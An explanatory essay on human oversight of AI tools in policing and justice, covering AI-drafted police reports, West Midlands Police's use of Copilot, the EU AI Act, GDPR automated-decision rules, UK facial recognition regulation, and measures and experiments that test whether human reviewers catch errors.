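An officer who was at the scene is better placed to check a draft report than a lawyer is to check an unfamiliar citation. Some errors are also obvious. In Heber City, Utah, where police were testing AI report software, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

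Plausible errors are more dangerous because they are easy to miss. If a transcript turns "I didn't hit him" into "I did hit him", the sentence still reads naturally, and an officer at the end of a long shift may not notice. The officer's memory is also a weaker check than it seems, because people can absorb details from an account they read soon after an event. Officers who write a report from scratch have to recall what happened, while those who use Draft One only have to check a finished account for errors.

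This matters most when a report gives the officer's reasons for a stop or search. Under American law, whether the stop or search was legal often depends on what the officer knew and suspected at the time. A recording cannot capture a suspicion the officer never voiced. If the AI draft includes a plausible reason and the officer leaves it in, a court may later treat it as the reason for the search.

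### Whether the software saves time

Draft One's main selling point is that it saves time. Adams and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *No Man's Hand*, a randomised trial in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. The trial covered 85 officers and 755 reports, some written with AI assistance and some without. The assistance made no significant difference to how long officers took to write reports. The researchers also compared more than 6,000 reports from a full year and again found no time saving.

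The result may mean that officers used the time they saved on typing to check the draft, as the rules intend. But they may equally have used it to fill in brackets or rearrange the text, and many routine reports are so short that there is little time to save. The trial measured how long reports took, not how accurate they were, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. The result does weaken the case for the product in departments that hoped to put more officers back on patrol.

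### The dispute over first drafts

The original AI draft would be the best evidence of whether an officer reviewed a report, because a defence lawyer could compare it with the signed version and see what the officer had changed. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft. Once an officer had submitted the final report, nobody could tell which sentences came from the software. An Axon product manager had said the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

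Axon has a reasonable argument for not keeping the AI drafts, since police do not usually keep every version of a report that an officer types by hand, and a defence lawyer could make a harmless correction look suspicious. However, an officer's own rough draft at least comes from the witness. When a contradiction emerges at trial, it matters whether the officer misremembered something or missed the software's mistake. Without the draft, an officer can also blame the software for a false statement, and nobody can prove otherwise.

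The share of AI drafts that officers sign unchanged would be hard to interpret, like any agreement rate. If officers sign 60% of drafts without changing a word, they may be neglecting the review, or the drafts may be accurate. To find out, a department would have to compare a random sample of the unchanged reports with the video and count the errors that officers missed.

Without waiting for such evidence, the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that it would not accept reports written with AI. It was concerned that officers would mistakenly approve errors in documents they certify as true.

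State legislatures have chosen milder rules. Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. A report written wholly or partly with AI must carry a notice saying so, and its author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. A defence lawyer who sees the notice knows to ask questions. The certification adds little, since officers were already responsible for the reports they signed.

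California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. Like Utah's law, it requires disclosure and an officer's signature, but police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and record who used the software and which video or audio it drew on. Outsiders can therefore use these records to check the report an officer signed, whereas under Utah's law they have to rely on the signature. The usefulness of California's law will depend on whether defence lawyers request the drafts and have time to compare them with the final reports.

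### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

Police also write documents that no court will examine. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in England advised local officials on the risks of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The officials then barred Maccabi's supporters from attending. The force's report included, as evidence, trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

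The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from an ordinary internet search. In January 2026, he acknowledged that the fictitious match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Like the American judges who were unsure about their clerks, Guildford was responsible for a document without knowing how his staff had produced it.

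Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the advice for the home secretary and found that the force had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The invented match was one of several inaccuracies, some of which had nothing to do with AI. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

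Cooke's finding means that simple over-reliance on Copilot does not fully explain the error, which is closer to selective adherence. The force would probably have been more sceptical of a false report that the supporters had always behaved well, because it would have contradicted what the force wanted to recommend. The claim was also unusually easy to check, since football clubs publish their results and West Ham could have confirmed by phone that the match never took place.

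## Human oversight duties and what makes them work

Human oversight laws try to make checks like the phone call to West Ham a duty. They require a capable person to review a system's output before it has effects, but they can't guarantee that this person will have the time, information or motive to do so.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed version of the human oversight duty. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include facial recognition searches, police tools that estimate a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, and systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law.

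Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that builds a system to design it so that a person can oversee it effectively while it is in use. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a court or police force, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

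Facial recognition has stricter rules. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate. The police also may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the basis of a search of stored images.

Neither article requires the overseer to catch a minimum share of errors. An organisation could therefore appoint a trained person with full authority to reject outputs and still not know whether that person ever rejects incorrect ones. Simple point scales may also fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

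The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance.

### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A separate directive sets a similar limit for police and other criminal justice authorities.

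The word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, since an organisation can add an employee who approves everything. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which scored people on how likely they were to repay. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

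The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the law would have left a gap in people's protection. The lender usually cannot explain how the agency calculated a score, and the agency would have had no duty to explain it because it would not have counted as making a decision.

The ruling depends on the score's influence rather than on who formally makes the decision, but that influence is hard to prove. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. This shows only how often lenders' decisions matched the score, and a lender might have refused many of the same people without the score, after reading their bank statements. A lawyer trying to extend the ruling to VioGén, a Spanish system with ratings that officers accept in 95% of cases, would have the same difficulty.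 The rule that officers may raise a rating but not lower it would be better evidence, because it prevents them from acting on their own judgment when they think a rating is too high.

### The UK's plan for a facial recognition law

The UK government announced a law specifically on police facial recognition on 4 November 2026. Under the plan, an independent watchdog would monitor police forces and could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology, according to the Home Office. Police technologies would need rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The government would also write a statutory code of practice with the watchdog.

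The watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government plans to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which would cover police and other public bodies in England and Wales.

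William Webster, the commissioner who currently oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, supports the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what "meaningful oversight" will "look like in practice", who will decide whether a technology works well enough to use, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He has seen forces differ in how they use live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist.

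The code does not exist yet, so nobody knows whether it will specify what evidence an investigator needs in addition to a match. That detail could matter more than the injunction, because a watchdog can ask a court to stop a force that ignores the rules, but an officer who arrests someone after a face match and a line-up may be following the rules.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

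Green makes the empirical claim that people often cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they judge the quality of an algorithm's advice poorly and tend to override it in the wrong cases. Green then argues that when governments adopt the policies anyway, the promise of human oversight can make a flawed or controversial tool seem safe enough to use. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

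Green therefore wants institutions to bear the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The second step fits the Michigan state police, who relied on Detroit's investigators to catch a wrong match, and the British police, who pointed to human checks when tests showed their algorithm was biased.

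The first step is less certain because performance varies widely between people and settings. A minority of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study outperformed the tool, and federal investigators corroborated their face matches after the Capitol attack. These examples show that oversight can work when people have useful information and time to look for it.

Researchers who are more optimistic than Green treat this as a design problem. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs four things: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and suitable intentions. A judge who sees a COMPAS score can ignore it but has little access to the facts behind it, because the method is secret. A tired officer with 100 victims to protect may have the power and the facts but lack the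 concentration to use them.

Green could accept most of this, since his proposal also depends on evidence that oversight works. The main disagreement is over what an agency should do while that evidence is missing. Green would have it wait. A supporter of the technology could reply that existing methods, such as relying on an unaided judge or a witness with a poor memory, have not been shown to work either.

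### How to test an overseer

An agency can test its overseers by planting errors. Airports already do this with X-ray software that inserts fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. A police force could similarly mix known false matches into the ones its analysts review, as long as a supervisor reveals the test before anybody contacts the supposed suspect.

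The test has to include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Let *L* be the harm of acting on a wrong output and *K* the harm of rejecting a right one. The reviewer improves on the tool alone when

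*whL* > (1 − *w*)*fK*.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The reviewer stops 30 wrong outputs but also rejects about 48 right ones. The review is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong output does at least 1.6 times the harm of rejecting a right one. Face matches easily meet that condition if rejecting a right match only delays an investigation and acting on a wrong one puts someone in jail. In bail cases, where both kinds of error can be serious, a reviewer with the same skill might do more harm than good.

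### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

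Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, which suggests that they either did not notice the discrimination or did not object to it. Oversight by experienced professionals therefore did not prevent discriminatory outcomes.

An invented example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose each of 100 jobs has one male and one female finalist of equal merit. A fair AI recommends 50 men, and a discriminatory one recommends 60. Professionals follow 80% of the recommendations, whatever the recommended finalist's gender, and hire the other finalist in the remaining 20%. With the discriminatory AI, they hire (0.8 × 60) + (0.2 × 40) = 56 men, so the excess over 50 falls from 10 to 6. An agency might credit its staff with removing 40% of the bias, even though they detected none of it and random overrides would have had the same effect.

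Interviews and workshops with some participants after the experiment suggested that people often put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Hiring and lending differ from policing and sentencing, and participants in an experiment do not face the people they reject. But the participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, so the study is more relevant to the AI Act than experiments with students.

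### Measures that support oversight

Courts, legislatures and police forces have tried or considered many ways to make human oversight more than a formal duty. These measures apply at different stages and address different departures from a tool's intended role.

| Measure | When it acts | Departure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed default | Before the decision | Disregard |
| Written reasons for overrides | During the decision | Disregard and selective adherence |
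| Independent corroboration | Before an arrest | Over-reliance |
| Second blind reviewer | After the first review | Over-reliance |
| Initial judgment recorded first | Before the output appears | Over-reliance |
| Training | Before the tool is used | Misreading |
| Logs and outside audit | After the decision | Repurposing and unchecked signatures |
| Personal sanctions | After harm or discovery | Unchecked signatures |

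A measure that corrects one departure from intended use can make another worse. For example, if making a tool's recommendation the default gets users to stop ignoring it, the tool's mistakes will also affect more decisions.

### Changed defaults

A default is the outcome that applies unless the official chooses otherwise. Changing it can alter decisions without improving anyone's understanding of risk, so it is useful where time is short. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where adding a lenient recommendation to existing risk levels raised the rate of lenient bail decisions, even though judges already had the information.

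The same feature makes defaults risky. Officials who go along with a default may not be checking it, so its value depends on whether the people who set it chose well. US immigration officials moved their tool's default towards detention by deleting the option to recommend release.

Defaults can also become less effective over time, as Kentucky's did. An agency that relies on a default therefore has to keep measuring what officials do, because the written rule doesn't change when they stop following it.

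### Written reasons for overrides

When people must give a reason for overriding an AI tool, overriding it takes more effort than agreeing with it. The requirement also creates a record that a supervisor or appeal court can read. Whether it makes people think harder depends on who will read the reason and what that reader wants to hear.

In the experiments reviewed in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), having to justify a judgment tended to improve people's thinking when they knew about the requirement in advance and did not know the reader's opinion. People who knew the reader's opinion tended to move towards it. Officials who must explain their decisions only when they override the tool know that the institution prefers them to follow it.

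That bias is useful if officials are ignoring a good recommendation, but harmful if they already follow a poor one too readily. An agency could reduce it by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agreed with the tool. Kentucky's rule was easy to satisfy, and a drop-down menu would make it even quicker to satisfy. Officials would have some cause to write better reasons if someone read them and sent back the empty ones.

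### Independent corroboration before an arrest

A corroboration rule, such as the one Detroit now has, requires a detective to have supporting evidence before asking for a warrant. A supervisor or judge can look for that evidence in the file, whereas a general instruction to be careful gives them nothing specific to check.

There is no direct evidence that the rule reduces wrongful arrests. The known cases indirectly support the idea that it does, since basic police work would probably have prevented most of them.

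The rule becomes a formality if detectives can satisfy it with another judgment about the same face, such as a witness's choice from a line-up. A better rule would list the evidence that counts, such as location records, stolen property or fingerprints, and exclude any identification that relies on comparing faces.

### A second blind reviewer

The AI Act's requirement that two people "separately" verify an identification could help, but only if the second person does not know what the first concluded. A 2004 fingerprint case shows why. The FBI searched a computer database for a print linked to the Madrid train bombings and received 20 candidates. An examiner picked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two colleagues and an independent court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to another man.

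*Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes an experiment based on that mistake. The researchers gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match years earlier, but told them that these were the prints wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three examiners called their pair a non-match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original answer. Five examiners are too few to estimate how common the effect is, but the experiment shows that information about someone else's conclusion can change an expert's reading of the same evidence.

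A second reviewer who receives a single candidate can tell that somebody has already chosen that person, even if the first reviewer's name is hidden. To blind the second review, the force should send the probe image with several candidates in a new order, and include some cases in which the first reviewer rejected all of them. New York's written procedure, in which other analysts review the first analyst's choice, lacks this protection.

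Two reviewers can make the same mistake even if neither sees the other's conclusion, because a close lookalike can fool them both. A second review also takes time, and busy analysts may stop doing it properly. Their employer can check how often the two reviewers disagree, because if they never do, they are probably not working separately.

### An initial judgment recorded before the output

An official who writes down a view before seeing the tool's output can compare the two. The agency can also measure how much officials rely on the tool by counting how often they change their views after seeing the output, and in which direction.

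In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI with 199 participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's. Others had to wait for the AI's advice or click to request it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which suggests that staff may resist them.

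The measure suits risk assessments better than face searches, because a detective with a blurred photograph usually has no initial suspect to name. Although it is meant to reduce over-reliance, it could also increase selective adherence, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it.

In a bail court where hearings last five minutes, judges might soon start entering the same initial judgment for every defendant. Recording initial judgments in only a random tenth of cases would take less time and still let the court estimate how much the tool changes decisions.

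### Training

Training can correct misunderstandings, such as the belief that a face match is evidence or that a "high risk" defendant will probably reoffend. It does little about heavy caseloads or fear of blame. Skitka's cockpit experiments suggest that explaining automation bias to people helps more than only telling them to verify.

Practice with a system that sometimes fails may work better than a lecture. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process. Those who had sometimes received wrong advice during training later checked the computer's diagnoses more thoroughly, although some checking remained incomplete. Courts could train judges and clerks the same way, using drafts with planted errors, including citations to real cases that do not support the point. A police force could include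 convincing false matches in its training.

Attendance lists are the usual record of training, but they don't show what people learned. Employers would learn more from a short test with real examples, particularly if staff had to retake it after the tool changed.

### Logs and outside audit

A log lets someone else reconstruct who ran a search, what the system returned and what happened next. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. In St. Louis, about two and a half years passed between Christopher Gatlin's line-up and the hearing at which a judge threw it out. If a force deletes its logs after six months, a defendant who learns about the search later may have nothing to examine. A better rule would require forces to keep the logs as long as the case file, much as California's rule does for AI-drafted police reports.

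The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited five police forces that use facial recognition. It sought "firm assurances that deployments are properly governed", according to an ICO statement in Police Professional's *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT*. The first audit, of South Wales and Gwent, found that their procedures provided "a high level of assurance", according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*.

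The overall results, which the ICO published in August 2026, were less reassuring. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the regulator made 107 recommendations across the five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO called for clearer senior oversight, better training, and staff who understand their own responsibilities. It also recommended that forces keep better records of where images came from and who received them, and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

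The average of 21 recommendations per force includes both breaches of the rules and suggestions for good practice, so it is not a count of breaches. The difference between types of search is more informative. Infosecurity Magazine reports that compliance was higher for live facial recognition than for searches of stored images. The arrests of Williams, Parks and Gatlin all began with searches of stored images. Police use live cameras in public, often amid protest and press attention, while a detective can search stored images from a desk without anyone outside the force noticing.

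Leicestershire Police began trialling facial recognition in 2015, though it has never used the live version. More than ten years later, the ICO still had to recommend that the force's policy should document its searches of the national police database, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. It also recommended technical training for the force's privacy staff, who would have to notice if colleagues misused the system.

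In Essex, independent tests of live facial recognition revealed more than the police force's equality assessment. Critics had attacked that assessment in 2025 for relying on tests of different software, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The force commissioned two outside studies and stopped using the cameras after one indicated possible bias. It last deployed them on 26 August 2025, before the ICO's auditors arrived that November, so the audit made the pause public but did not cause it.

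One study, by Cambridge University, found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than participants from other ethnic groups. The other, by the National Physical Laboratory, found that it was most likely to match Black men correctly and least likely to match white men correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Essex Police said this second result showed no statistically relevant bias. But both studies found higher recognition rates for Black people, and a non-significant difference can still be real, so the two are more consistent than that suggests. The force revised its procedures and said it was confident about using the system again.

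The Essex results concern correct matches, so they do not show that the system misidentifies innocent Black people more often. But they can mean unequal treatment, because a Black person on a watchlist would be more likely to be caught than a white person on the same list. A reviewer who checks one match at a time would not see this pattern, since every match could be correct. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) recommends that all forces routinely test for bias, including bias that comes from who is on the watchlist.

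Audits also have limits as a check on individual decisions. The ICO's *West Yorkshire Police* (2026) reports that the force consented to its audit. Consent can make staff more willing to talk, but a regulator that relies on it may not reach the forces with the most to hide. Publication can also be selective. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the ICO said its recommendations were specific to each force and that only widely applicable findings would go into the later joint report.

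A police force can have good policies and records even if its detectives do not look for enough other evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that police inspectors found some detectives who did not. An audit becomes a formality when a force responds by correcting its documents and the auditors return only to read the new versions. Auditors could avoid this by choosing finished cases at random and tracing each one from the search to the arrest.

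### Personal sanctions

The risk of a fine or suspension gives the person who signs a document a reason to check it. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports some support for this from another experiment with simulated flight tasks. Participants who knew they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The effect depended on what they were accountable for, which suggests that an employer who mainly rewards speed may undo it.

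Sanctions are easiest to justify when the check takes little effort and is within the person's power. It is fair to punish a lawyer who files an invented citation, because a lawyer can look up a case. But a judge cannot recalculate a secret COMPAS score, and a patrol officer cannot measure an algorithm's error rate. Punishing them for the tool's hidden faults would shift the blame onto them, as Green fears. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

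It is still unclear how much sanctions have deterred lawyers from filing invented citations. Severe penalties can also encourage lawyers to hide the error, which takes up more court time than promptly admitting it would.

Organisations can turn personal responsibility into a formality by making staff sign a certificate and changing nothing else. The certificate protects the employer, but staff still have the same number of cases and the same few minutes for each. Sanctions on supervisors address this more directly because supervisors control workloads and decide who checks the draft. The UK's planned injunction goes further because it could stop a whole police force from using the technology. However, the government intends it only for extreme cases, so it is unlikely to influence a detective deciding whether to skip a phone call.
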